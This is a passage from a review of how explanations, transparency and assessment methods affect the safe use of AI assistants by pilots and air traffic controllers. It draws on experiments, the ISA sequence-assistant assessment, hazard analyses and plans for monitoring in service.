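Some explanations meant for controllers have not yet been tested with them. Mehmeti and colleagues present their sensitivity charts for the no-fly-zone network as a way to build operators' trust, but their experiment had no human participants. In one sample flight, the network was highly sensitive to the zone's coordinates when the aircraft was near the zone, and they interpreted this as a sign that the network was focusing on safety.

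That reading may be wrong because the zone stayed in one place, so the network could have learned to avoid it from the aircraft's position alone. A high sensitivity to the zone's coordinates would then show only how the network's output would change if the zone moved, which never happened in training.

The charts also measure the score of the network's best option, but the network's choice depends on the differences between scores. If changing one input raised the scores for turning left, turning right and flying straight by the same amount, the chart would show that input as very important, even though the change would not alter the aircraft's path.

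The network may still steer well despite both points. But a controller reassured by the chart might be relying on an invalid explanation, and asking whether the controller liked it would not reveal this. The researchers plan to add other kinds of explanation, including counterfactual ones, which describe what would have to be different for the network to choose something else. Counterfactual explanations would be closer to a controller's question, and testers could check them by making the described change and seeing whether the network chooses differently.

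### What transparency costs pilots

The most detailed recent experiment with pilots found that showing more about the automation made things worse. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 US Army aviators a computer-based test of four simultaneous tasks. A model estimated each pilot's workload, and the automation could take over part of the work.

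The researchers varied the type of display and whether the handover to automation was voluntary or forced. The transparent display showed the automation's state and the reason for what it was doing, while the opaque one did not. Each pilot completed a session with each of the four combinations.

| Outcome | Transparent display, compared with opaque | Voluntary handover, compared with forced |
| --- | --- | --- |
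| Workload | Higher (p = 0.002) | The effect of the display depended on the type of handover (p = 0.006) |
| Situation awareness | Poorer comprehension and projection (p = 0.005) | Better comprehension across handovers (p < 0.001) |
| Trust | No significant increase (p = 0.098) | Reliance better matched to the situation, with less unnecessary monitoring (p = 0.002) |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence of an effect. Pilots monitored the system less well and handled several tasks less efficiently with transparency, which the researchers had expected to reduce workload. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones.

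Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with further information on request or in particular phases of a mission, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They report workload, awareness and trust, so a display that takes up attention might still be worth having for the one occasion when the automation is wrong. The test also keeps pilots constantly busy, unlike many hours of airline flying. The result applies only to the transparent display they built, which might have been clumsy. But it does show that designers cannot assume pilots will absorb extra information without effort.

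Studies of airline cockpits have had more favorable results for explanations, but have not shown much benefit from them. DLR has developed an experimental assistant called the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which can monitor a route and recommend alternative airports. For the master's thesis *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested it with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, giving one group more explanatory detail than the other.

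The pilots were willing to use the assistant and gave it a usability score of about 75 out of 100. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found it, except that in the second session, pilots given more detail were more likely to feel they had enough information to trust it appropriately. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust, and with several measures, the one significant result could have occurred by chance.

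In a later poster, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (2026), Ternus compared two versions of the interface and similarly concluded that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate, which is what designers should want. However, pilots who feel able to judge their trust may still judge it wrongly. To test this, researchers would have to give pilots some bad recommendations and see whether trust fell at the right moments.

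Larger cockpit trials may provide more evidence. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three situations in a DLR simulator, each with and without AIR-DA, an assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust, but DLR (2025) had yet to analyse the results when it announced the study. Comparing flights with and without AIR-DA will show whether the assistant as a whole helps, but not how much of any benefit comes from its explanations.

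### Earlier projects in air traffic control

Two European projects tested transparency with controllers several years before the findings on Hawk and Falcon appeared. MAHALO, which ended in 2022, varied how much information a conflict resolution tool gave about its advice and how closely that advice matched the controller's own style. Its machine-learning model could imitate how a particular controller had solved earlier conflicts.

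The idea came from work that Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst published in 2014. They recorded 16 controllers solving conflicts in a simulator, then showed each controller disguised replays of their own solutions, presented as the computer's advice. Controllers accepted these more often and more quickly than solutions that differed from their own, but they still rejected some of their own solutions.

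Matching advice to the controller using the system could prevent surprises without any explanation, because the system would do what the controller expected. But a system that imitates a controller may also repeat mistakes which that controller is the least likely person to notice, and it would not offer a second opinion. How often controllers accept the advice is therefore an especially poor measure of safety for this kind of tool.

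ARTIMATION, another European project of the same period, compared ways of presenting an algorithm's solution to a conflict. One display showed only the solution, another used a heat map of the possibilities, and a third presented a visual story of how the algorithm reached the solution. The researchers collected controllers' opinions and measured their brain activity. Those measures can show how controllers respond to a display but can't replace a test of what controllers do when the solution is wrong.

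In a review first published in 2022, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir examined 17 controlled experiments on transparency from several safety-critical fields. They found a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

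That variation may help explain why the Army experiment had a different result. Its pilots were carrying out several tasks themselves while the automation switched on and off, so reading about the automation took attention from those tasks. A controller considering a proposal already has to look at it, and the reason for it can appear in the same place.

### When explanations make errors harder to reject

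Showing that people perform better with explanations does not show that they catch more errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Assume that people who reject good advice make a wrong decision and people who reject bad advice make a right one. These invented figures show what a merely persuasive explanation could do:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
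| Good recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 78 | 88 |
| Bad recommendations accepted, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 91 |

Performance improved by seven points, but people let through almost twice as many of the AI's errors. That might be a good trade-off in an office, but whether it is acceptable in a control room depends on the consequences of the three additional errors.

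Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found the harmful half of this pattern in a hiring experiment, reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how factors such as grades and English skills had affected the score.

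The charts should have made the errors visible to anyone who compared them with the CVs. For one applicant with a wrong score, the chart showed English skills and the final grade as weaknesses, although the CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade.

| Average across both groups | Accurate scores | Wrong scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How unexpected the score was, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
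| Trust in the algorithm, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Distance between the algorithm's score and the participant's rating | 15 points | 27 points |

Participants noticed the errors to some extent, since they found the wrong scores more surprising and moved further away from them. But participants who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. Explanations made no significant difference for accurate scores.

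The explanatory charts increased people's sense that they understood the algorithm from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but did not make the wrong scores seem more unexpected or the algorithm seem more competent. The over-reliance appeared only in the ratings of applicants with wrong scores. Researchers who had asked only about understanding would have concluded that the charts worked.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may persuade people regardless of its content. But rating applicants in an online study is very different from separating aircraft, and only about 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters. The researchers also tested only one kind of chart. The result shows that explanations can increase over-reliance even when they contain the clue to the error, but it does not show how often this would happen to controllers.

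A study of patient monitoring suggests that people with relevant information can still follow a wrong prediction in a safety-critical task. Participants used an AI to help judge whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, their performance got worse by more than 100%. This happened even when the accompanying explanatory data did not support the prediction. The percentages depend on how the researchers scored decisions, so they cannot be applied to aviation. The imbalance is worrying because a few very wrong predictions could cancel out the benefit of many good ones.

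*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the researchers behind that work, argues that an average can hide rare but severe failures. It recommends measuring how people perform when the AI's performance is strong, mediocre and poor. For explanations, this would mean reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as the hiring experiment did.

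### Telling people where the AI goes wrong

Explanations work better against errors when they describe the system's weaknesses. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people controlled a changing process with an AI's help. One group received information about a specific weakness, including where errors could occur, and another did not. The second experiment was more demanding and added a group that worked without AI.

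Participants who knew about the AI's weakness performed better than the others, particularly when the AI made mistakes. After working with the AI, they trusted it no less than the others did. So they were more careful where the AI was likely to be wrong without becoming more suspicious of it in general, much as the UK controllers are with their existing tools.

This is some of the best evidence for latent explainability, or knowledge gained in training. People need to understand one limitation, but they do not need to read anything during a task or follow each decision. A pilot who knows that a diversion assistant ignores fuel leaks is in a similar position.

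The method requires developers to know about a weakness before they can warn people about it. People who know about one weakness might also check less carefully elsewhere. The experiments do not rule this out, because they only tested a weakness that participants had heard about.

A simpler task produced smaller gains. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified others by income. Those who worked alone got about 78% right, compared with 82.5% for those whose AI helper also reported its confidence and 81.5% for those whose helper described its own strengths and weaknesses. These gains amount to one or two more correct answers out of 40. They include the benefit of having an AI at all, so the description of strengths and weaknesses accounts for only part of a small gain, and it did no better than a confidence figure.

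Another approach is to show a rejected alternative next to the recommendation. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested these contrastive explanations with people supervising a collision avoidance system for ships. Participants generally found them satisfying and said that comparing two manoeuvres helped them understand the system's reasoning. One said that in one trial the alternative made the proposed manoeuvre easier to accept.

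Supervisors can check a comparison against the traffic, which they can't do with a bare reason. But the system chooses which alternative to display, and if it shows an obviously bad one, its own choice will look good even when a third option would have been better. Letting supervisors enter their own alternative would reduce this problem. Some responses in the ship study also suggested a system that supervisors could question in more depth.

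### The case for explanations

Defenders of explanations can point to a larger body of evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates as new experiments appear, compares people working with AI to people working alone. The gains from working with AI were larger in experiments where the AI explained its output (p = 0.002).

This is a correlation across experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It doesn't rule out persuasion either. The strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether it was better than the person at the task. When it was, an explanation that only got people to follow the AI more often would have raised their performance, as in the invented example above.

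A stricter test is whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which researchers call synergy. Someone who always follows the AI can only match it, so synergy requires people to reject at least some bad advice or contribute something the AI lacks. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants received feedback on whether their decisions were right, and with negative synergy when they didn't.

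The reanalysis is tentative and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly, but it offers a plausible reason for the conflicting results. To learn which explanations deserve attention, people need to find out when one has misled them. Participants who rate six job applicants and never learn the right answers cannot find this out.

Pilots and controllers have better opportunities in some ways, because they train for years and use the same equipment every day. But normal operations often give them poor feedback about advice. A crew that diverts to one airport doesn't find out what would have happened at another, and a controller who accepts a new route may see only that nothing went wrong. Simulator training can fill this gap if instructors include bad advice with convincing explanations and review the results afterwards.

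### Rare failures are hard to study

Researchers who want to test error detection have to plant extra mistakes in the AI's recommendations, because serious mistakes can otherwise be too rare to study. If an AI makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 recommendations, for example, 24 controllers who each receive 40 recommendations in a simulator will see about one mistake between them.

Planting more errors in a tool's advice leads participants to expect them. Someone who has already met three errors will look for a fourth. The test will then make people seem more vigilant than they would be at work, where a controller who has used a reliable tool for a year may have stopped looking for errors. Researchers can partly avoid this by giving each participant a long run of good advice followed by a single error, but they then get only one useful measurement per person.

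Small studies also cannot support strong claims about reliability. If 24 participants each faced ten planted errors and caught all 240, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 80, at the 95% confidence level and treating each error as an independent test. Showing by the same standard that people miss no more than one error in 10,000 would require about 30,000 errors without a miss, far more than any simulator study of explanations has included.

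Small experiments are good at revealing that a display distracts people or leads them to accept an obvious error, and a designer can act on that before anyone uses the display in operation. They are much weaker evidence that users will reliably catch the AI's errors.

### Results that bear on automation surprise

Few of these experiments measured surprise. The hiring study came closest by asking participants whether they had expected each score. Surprise was useful there. The more unexpected a score seemed, the further people moved away from it and the less they trusted the algorithm. This complicates using explanations to prevent surprises. An explanation helps if it makes correct but unfamiliar behaviour easier to expect, but it removes a warning if it makes a wrong output seem reasonable. Hunsicker and colleagues therefore propose explanations that make people more likely to notice when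 an output conflicts with what they know.

In the Army experiment's forced condition, automation took over without the pilot's consent, much as an autopilot changes mode by itself. Pilots kept a better understanding of the situation when the handover was voluntary, and this effect was larger than the effect of the display. For surprises caused by such changes, giving pilots control over when the automation changes may work better than explaining the change. Pilots can't always have that control, since an automatic level-off that waited for permission could come too late.

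Telling people about an AI's weaknesses shapes what they expect before it makes an error. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, informed participants knew where the AI might go wrong, so an error there should have surprised them less. This is an inference from their performance, because the reported results cover performance and trust, not surprise.

Researchers have also tried to help pilots after a surprise has begun. Linköping University's *HAIKU* describes a European project to develop digital assistants for six uses in aviation, including helping pilots with startle. *FOCUS* presents such an assistant for a pilot flying alone. It slowly varies the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. Five professional pilots tried it in two startling and surprising scenarios in an A320 simulator and welcomed it. Their response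 justifies developing it further, but the trial was qualitative and intended to improve the design, so it provides little evidence about whether pilots recover faster. The assistant must also correctly identify what the pilot has missed.

A trial by the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Stanford University may provide more direct evidence. FlightGlobal reports that 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI copilot, while researchers measured their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. The team used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. The results were not yet available at the time of the report.

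Even that trial concerns what pilots do after something has gone wrong. Researchers could test directly whether explanations prevent surprises by stopping the simulation just before the automation acts and asking users what they think it will do next. They could then compare the answers of people who had different explanations, including in cases where the system was about to make a mistake. On the MD-88, the question would have been whether the aircraft was going to level off at 5,000 feet.

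## Assessing an AI-based system together with its users and procedures

Most experiments on explanations test one display at a time. Before putting an AI-based system into service, an air traffic control provider also has to know how the system will fit with its procedures, training and rosters. Stroeve and colleagues developed a method for assessing all of these together. They tried it on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), one of the six assistants from the HAIKU project. ISA is a prototype for the control tower at Alicante in Spain, where arrivals and departures share one runway.

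### The sequence assistant

ISA proposes the order in which the next aircraft should use the runway. A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds each arrival needs to land. Conventional optimisation software then calculates the order from these predictions and other data, such as taxi times and departure slots. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of training simulations that included about 10,000 landings.

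When ISA changes the order, the affected positions blink on the controller's electronic flight strips. A magenta box marks the change, and a short text gives the reason, such as an aircraft approaching too fast. The controller has no button to press and responds by clearing aircraft. A controller who agrees clears them in the new order. If the controller disagrees and clears a different aircraft, ISA updates the sequence. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

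No aircraft moves without a clearance, so the controller keeps full authority and ISA counts as Level 2A. But the displayed plan can change while the controller is looking out of the window. This is much like an autopilot changing mode automatically, which many cockpits also highlight for about ten seconds.

### Seven steps from scenarios to ratings

Stroeve and colleagues assessed ISA in seven of the method's ten areas of performance: safety, resilience, human factors, efficiency, accountability, responsibility and liability. They left out security and two kinds of sustainability. The system they assessed includes pilots, whom the legal definition of a functional system excludes.

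| Step | What it involved for ISA |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Set objectives, scope and criteria | Compare ISA with current tower operations in the seven areas |
| 2. Describe the whole system | Cover controllers, supervisor, pilots, procedures, ISA and other equipment |
| 3. Identify varying conditions | List distractions, slow pilots, blocked radios, shift changes and wrong predictions |
| 4. Construct critical scenarios | Combine these conditions into events that could lead to a runway conflict |
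| 5. Assess each area | Use workshops, checklists, a simulation and an interview |
| 6. Evaluate the results together | Rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, with several ratings where the evidence is unclear |
| 7. Improve the assessment | Propose further tests where the evidence is too weak |

In one scenario, a departing aircraft is waiting for an arrival to land. ISA predicts that there is enough time for the departure to go first and changes the order, but something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. The controller later sees the new order, hesitates and clears the departure. By then the arrival is too close, and its crew abandon the landing to avoid a collision. ISA's prediction may have been correct when ISA changed the order.

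In another scenario, ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure, and the controller disagrees and clears the departure anyway. The arrival may have to abandon its landing if ISA was right, but if ISA was wrong, the controller has avoided an unnecessary delay. A provider therefore cannot judge ISA by how often controllers follow it.

### What the assessment found

The quickest methods took a day or two. One expert answered 108 safety questions in under two hours, and the answers showed that the design did not yet account for fuel emergencies, hijackings or military activity.

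Six people, including three tower controllers, then spent a day on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a group goes through a task step by step and uses guidewords such as "not done" and "later than" to think of ways it could go wrong. The group concluded that if ISA failed to detect a fast arrival, the controller would change the order of aircraft without its help, perhaps a little late. They thought a false alarm would be more serious, because it could lead to a dangerous order and the controller might lose time finding the error.

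After using ISA in a simulator, the controllers were confident that they could compensate for its failures. That experience gives their opinion some weight, but nobody had tested whether they could. They also suggested using ISA only part of the time, to keep up their own skills.

In spring 2025, eight controllers used ISA in a full tower simulator, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They valued it as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear, although some wanted them earlier. They asked for faster updates and for sequence changes to be easier to see. Some found ISA too cautious to improve efficiency. The simulation did not test whether controllers would notice a wrong sequence.

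Stroeve and colleagues at first could not rule out any of the three safety ratings, "acceptable", "tolerable" or "unacceptable". For the final prototype, they ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, but not for responsibility and liability. The safety rating seems generous, because they also list undetected sequencing errors as a possible cause of a runway incursion. They describe the ratings as illustrative, and a provider should not treat them as approval.

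ISA's developers had trained its arrival-time model on simulated traffic, so the simulated trial could not show how well the model would work with real aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing it on operational data that includes abnormal winds and military flights.

The assessment's main practical result was a list of design changes, all of which the developers and managers accepted. The changes included an indication of how certain ISA's advice is, training on when that advice is less reliable, and regular work without ISA. ISA did not move on to trials in an operational tower.

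ISA might save more time if it adapted to each controller's working style. But a controller who had set it to leave smaller margins might be more exposed to blame after an accident, and colleagues would be working to different levels of risk. Looking at several areas together revealed this conflict, which a study of efficiency alone could have missed. Managers still have to decide what to do about it.

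### Human factors requirements

A design team can also check an assistant against the 165 requirements, phrased as questions, that Kirwan (2025) proposes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. They cover eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, errors and failures, training, and organisational readiness. Fifty-one of the requirements overlap with EASA's guidance.

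Several of the questions directly concern automation surprise. Does the user have a mental model of how the AI does each task? If the AI unexpectedly hands back control, does the user have enough information to take over safely? Has the user seen examples of wrong advice from the AI in training? Does the user have enough displays independent of the AI to check what is really happening?

Kirwan reviewed three HAIKU assistants with their design teams, usually spending a day on each. One helps a pilot recover from startle, one suggests diversion airports, and the third is ISA.

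| Question | Startle assistant | Diversion assistant | ISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the user see the AI's picture of the situation? | Yes, in a summary on a tablet | Yes, on a map with further explanation | Only its result and one line of explanation |
| Can the user change its settings to explore alternatives? | No | Yes, by changing the priority of its goals | No |
| Have users learned to recognise its malfunctions? | No | No | No |
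| Can users detect its errors? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" answers in the last row are weak evidence. Kirwan reports that users noticed when something was incorrect, usually because of an error in the assistant's database, but any error they missed would not have appeared in their answers. The later assessment of ISA, which Kirwan co-wrote, says that users' ability to detect errors had yet to be tested.

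The reviews were more useful for improving the designs. The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues for its designers to consider, including whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The design teams found the process useful, but nobody compared their assistants with ones designed without it. Someone also has to test how users respond to the errors that a checklist can prompt a team to consider.

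### The European and American guidance

Kirwan built partly on the SESAR human performance assessment process. EASA also refers AI developers to this process. Air traffic control has no Europe-wide equivalent of the cockpit usability rule, but the SESAR process offers guidance that partly fills this gap. It covers roles and responsibilities, the interface between people and machines, teams and communication, and the transition to operations.

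Under each heading, the assessors break a broad claim into smaller ones they can check. For example, a claim that controllers can perform their new role might depend on whether the workload is acceptable and whether everyone knows who acts when the tool fails. The assessors decide what evidence each claim needs and collect it as the design matures. They end up with a human factors case, which shows where the design complies with human factors principles, where it does not, and where it does not need to.

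The SESAR process predates current AI assistants. Kirwan's requirements add subjects such as AI autonomy, explainability and dialogue with an AI, and cover training and staffing more fully.

The FAA commissioned its own guidance from a team at Ohio State University. Work began in December 2022 with about $913,000 in funding, according to the FAA's project record, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*. The project produced Smith, Roth and colleagues' *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Nadine Sarter, one of the researchers who first described automation surprise, is a co-author.

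The American guidance focuses on decision support tools for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. These tools may raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans, as SMART now does with routes over the United States. The intended readers include programme managers and systems engineers as well as human factors specialists. This matters because the people who buy a system and set its schedule can decide whether there is time to test it with users.

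Philip Smith, the lead author, had studied a related problem in the 1990s with Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton. They found that an early suggestion from a flight planning tool could affect how dispatchers and pilots assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. The person who makes the final decision may therefore be a less independent check than someone would expect from a diagram of the system. Testers can examine this by having some users make their own plan before they see the tool's advice.

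### Tracing one unsafe clearance with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, the control-based approach to safety. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws who controls what and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

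Stroeve and colleagues suggest adding STPA to their method but did not use it on ISA. In their example of a distracted controller, the unsafe control action would be a take-off clearance given after the arriving aircraft has come too close. At 140 knots, an arrival covers about 1.2 nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a short delay can make a safe order unsafe.

| Part of the system | How it could contribute | Possible requirement |
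| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | After ten seconds, a change the controller missed looks the same as one the controller accepted | Keep the change marked until the controller responds, and show when it will stop being safe |
| Procedure | The controller treats the displayed order as confirmation that there is enough time | Check the arrival's position again before each take-off clearance |
| Training | The controller has practised only with advice that was still valid | Practise with advice that was right when ISA gave it but is now out of date |
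| Staffing | The controller is dealing with the event near the runway and watching the sequence alone | Specify when a colleague must take over one task, or when to switch ISA off |

This can happen without any part of the system failing. The prediction can be accurate, the display can work as designed and the controller can follow the displayed order. An analyst who looked only for broken components would find nothing wrong. The guideword "later than" could have revealed the same problem in the HAZOP, but STPA requires the analyst to trace the clearance back to what the controller believed and why.

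The possible requirements also need to be assessed. A mark that stays on the strip could become clutter in a busy hour, and a colleague who takes over a task needs to know about the pending change. STPA doesn't estimate how likely the unsafe clearance is, so it cannot establish whether the four new requirements reduce the risk enough.

All these methods depend partly on what the analysts can imagine. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) try to widen the search by using a language model to generate scenarios based on NASA's database of voluntary safety reports. Each scenario comes with links to similar reports and a score that measures how much precedent there is for its combination of causes, not how likely the scenario is.

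The method is less suited to a tool like ISA. Reports written before a tool enters service can't describe how people misunderstand it. Mascia and colleagues also left out the database's fields on a second aircraft to keep the prompts short, but a runway conflict usually involves two aircraft. A controller who has used the tool would still need to help write the scenarios.

### Testing for surprises before service

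Stroeve and colleagues recommend following up the ISA assessment by giving controllers some wrong sequences to see whether they notice. The controllers should not know when the errors will come. Some errors should be obvious, such as ISA switching off, and others should be hard to notice, such as a display that stops updating or a prediction that is off by 40 seconds. Some controllers should handle the same traffic without ISA, because people also make sequencing errors on their own.

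As in the experiments on explanations, a test with a small group could not prove that people are a dependable safeguard. If eight controllers each faced one wrong sequence and all eight caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

Testers should also take the system outside its operational design domain (ODD). For ISA, they could introduce a military aircraft with an unusual speed profile, or wind conditions that were missing from the training data. They could run the event once with a working ODD alert and once without, using different controllers each time. The run with the alert would show whether controllers know what to do when it appears, and the run without it would show whether they can recognise the problem themselves if the monitor misses it.

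Handovers need a test with at least two controllers. The HAZOP covered shift changes, but each session of the ISA simulation had only one controller. Testers could schedule a handover just after ISA changes the order, then ask the incoming controller which parts of the sequence the outgoing controller had chosen and which ISA had changed. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding that could lead to an unsafe clearance.

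An updated model is harder to test because users first need time to get used to the old version. After several sessions, testers could switch to the new version and include situations where the two give different advice. One group could receive only a notice of the update, while another practised with examples of the differences. If the first group kept expecting the old behaviour, the provider would know that a notice was not enough. Kirwan suggests simulations lasting months, which would also show whether people check less as they come to rely on a tool, but few providers could spare many controllers for that long.

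Researchers have no agreed measure of surprise. They can ask users to predict what the system will do, ask them afterwards whether they were surprised, or measure their response times. The results may disagree, because a controller can predict a change correctly and still respond slowly, or miss a change and feel no surprise. Since automation surprise depends on expectation, a test should at least record what the user expected, what the system did, when the user noticed the difference and what happened next. Before the first session, the testers should decide how to count these events.

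### A controller's exam for AI agents

Project Bluebird, whose agents Hawk and Falcon appeared in the experiments on transparency, adapted the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers so that software agents can take its practical assessment. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes this work.

Human trainees spend five months on the course and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents can practise on these exercises any number of times, but the exam exercises are hidden from them. For the exam, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations. Instructors write a report on each simulation and grade the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considers the reports as a whole and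 decides whether the agent is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

This tests more than whether aircraft stay five miles apart. The course teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if the controller gives no further instructions. An agent that worked this way would be safer to take over from, because the person would have some time to respond if it shut down unexpectedly. A simple count of conflicts might not distinguish such an agent from one that depends on a correction every few seconds.

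Expert judgement can vary, so the researchers checked whether instructors agreed with one another. They mixed recordings of agents with recordings of human trainees and had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 scenarios. This is much better than relying on a single expert, although instructors who agree can still miss the same things.

The exam leaves out communication and human factors. It tests whether an agent can control traffic, and instructors observe the agent without having to work with it. An agent could pass and still confuse a colleague who had to take over halfway through its plan. A pass may also be weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a trainee. Examiners can infer a lot from 90 minutes of a person's work because they know how people tend to learn and fail, but they have much less experience of how software behaves outside the exercises it has been given.

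### Assuring the simulator

The results of such a test are only as good as the simulation. Bluebird's agents train and take their exam in a digital twin, a computer model of UK en-route airspace that can replay recorded flights and predict new ones. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for showing that the twin is good enough.

The assurance case for the twin is a structured argument that connects one main claim to smaller claims and the evidence for each. The main claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". The argument has four parts, covering the incoming data, the virtual environment, the prediction of aircraft paths and the AI agents that use them. Each part relies on the one before it.

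Recorded data sometimes label an instruction to descend when ready as one to descend now, which could easily mislead an agent because the simulated aircraft would start down too early. The researchers correct this by using radar data to see when the real aircraft began to descend. The twin does not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as slowing down a certain distance before a waypoint, so tests in the twin cannot show how an agent would handle them.

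Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. They do not claim to have met their goal, and the goal does not include safety. The case is useful because it shows others what evidence is missing, but a provider could not use it to justify putting an agent into service.

Bluebird has recently gained access to live operational data. In a shadow trial, the agents could work on real traffic without their instructions reaching any aircraft. The researchers want the twin to alert agents when the data fall outside the conditions it was built for, and suggest that an agent might one day respond by giving up control. A shadow trial could show how often that would happen. But a person would then have to take over, probably in unusual traffic, and only a test with controllers could show whether that person would be ready.

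### Recording and monitoring in service

Testing before service will miss some surprises, so the provider has to keep looking for them once the system is in service. The provider needs records of how the system behaves and interacts with the user, which EASA's objective EXP-09 covers.

Recording the interaction takes some planning. With ISA, for example, controllers accept a sequence by following it, so a log of proposals and clearances would look the same whether a controller had agreed with a change or never noticed it. An acknowledgement button would provide some evidence, but it would add work, and busy controllers might press it without thinking. Eye-tracking could show where they looked, although many might object to constant monitoring. A simpler option is to review a sample of changes with the controllers soon after their shift.

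The provider would have reason to investigate if the log showed controllers repeatedly reversing a change, switching ISA off in certain winds, or clearing a departure just before an arrival abandons its landing. A fall in the number of rejected proposals would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that ISA had improved or that controllers had stopped checking its proposals. The provider could find out which by having experts review a random sample of accepted proposals, including ones that caused no trouble.

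Each record should include the software version so that analysts can compare behaviour before and after an update. Analysts also need the total number of proposals to calculate the rate of reported surprise.

Stroeve and colleagues interviewed a director of the air traffic organisation that helped develop ISA. The director promised constant monitoring of its performance and a set of simulation checks whenever the developers used new training data. After a serious incident, the organisation would relieve the controller, suspend ISA, keep its logs and restore the service, probably at lower capacity. ISA was not yet in use, and the assessment found that the organisation had not defined how it would monitor risks and learn from operations with ISA.

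Logs can't replace reports from users, who may be the only people who know what they expected. Controllers are more likely to report a surprise if they trust the provider not to punish an honest mistake. AI could make that trust harder to build, because a controller might face blame for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. The provider should therefore decide how it will use the records before it starts collecting them.

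### Why component assurance is still necessary

Assessing people, procedures and equipment together can't replace detailed testing of the AI component. An hour of the ISA simulation covered at most about 40 aircraft movements, and Stroeve and colleagues estimate that preparing, running and analysing it took eight people 90 days. Engineers could run the arrival-time model on many thousands of recorded landings without taking up any controllers' time.

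They can also look for weaknesses that don't show in an average. Keane and colleagues plan to check their path predictions separately for different aircraft types and manoeuvres, because a model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for one of them. A small simulation might never include that aircraft or manoeuvre, and a controller who encountered it in service might have no reason to doubt the prediction.

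Mascia and colleagues make a similar distinction in hazard analysis. They say that studying operational hazards, which arise from combinations of weather, traffic and people's actions, complements the functional hazard assessment that manufacturers carry out on aircraft systems.

The results of each kind of assessment can improve the other. If a safety assessment assumes that ISA's predictions are accurate to within 15 seconds, that assumption becomes a requirement for the model. Engineers then test whether the model meets it. If they find that errors reach 40 seconds for military aircraft in strong winds, the provider can exclude those flights from ISA's ODD and simulate them to test whether controllers notice when the exclusion fails.
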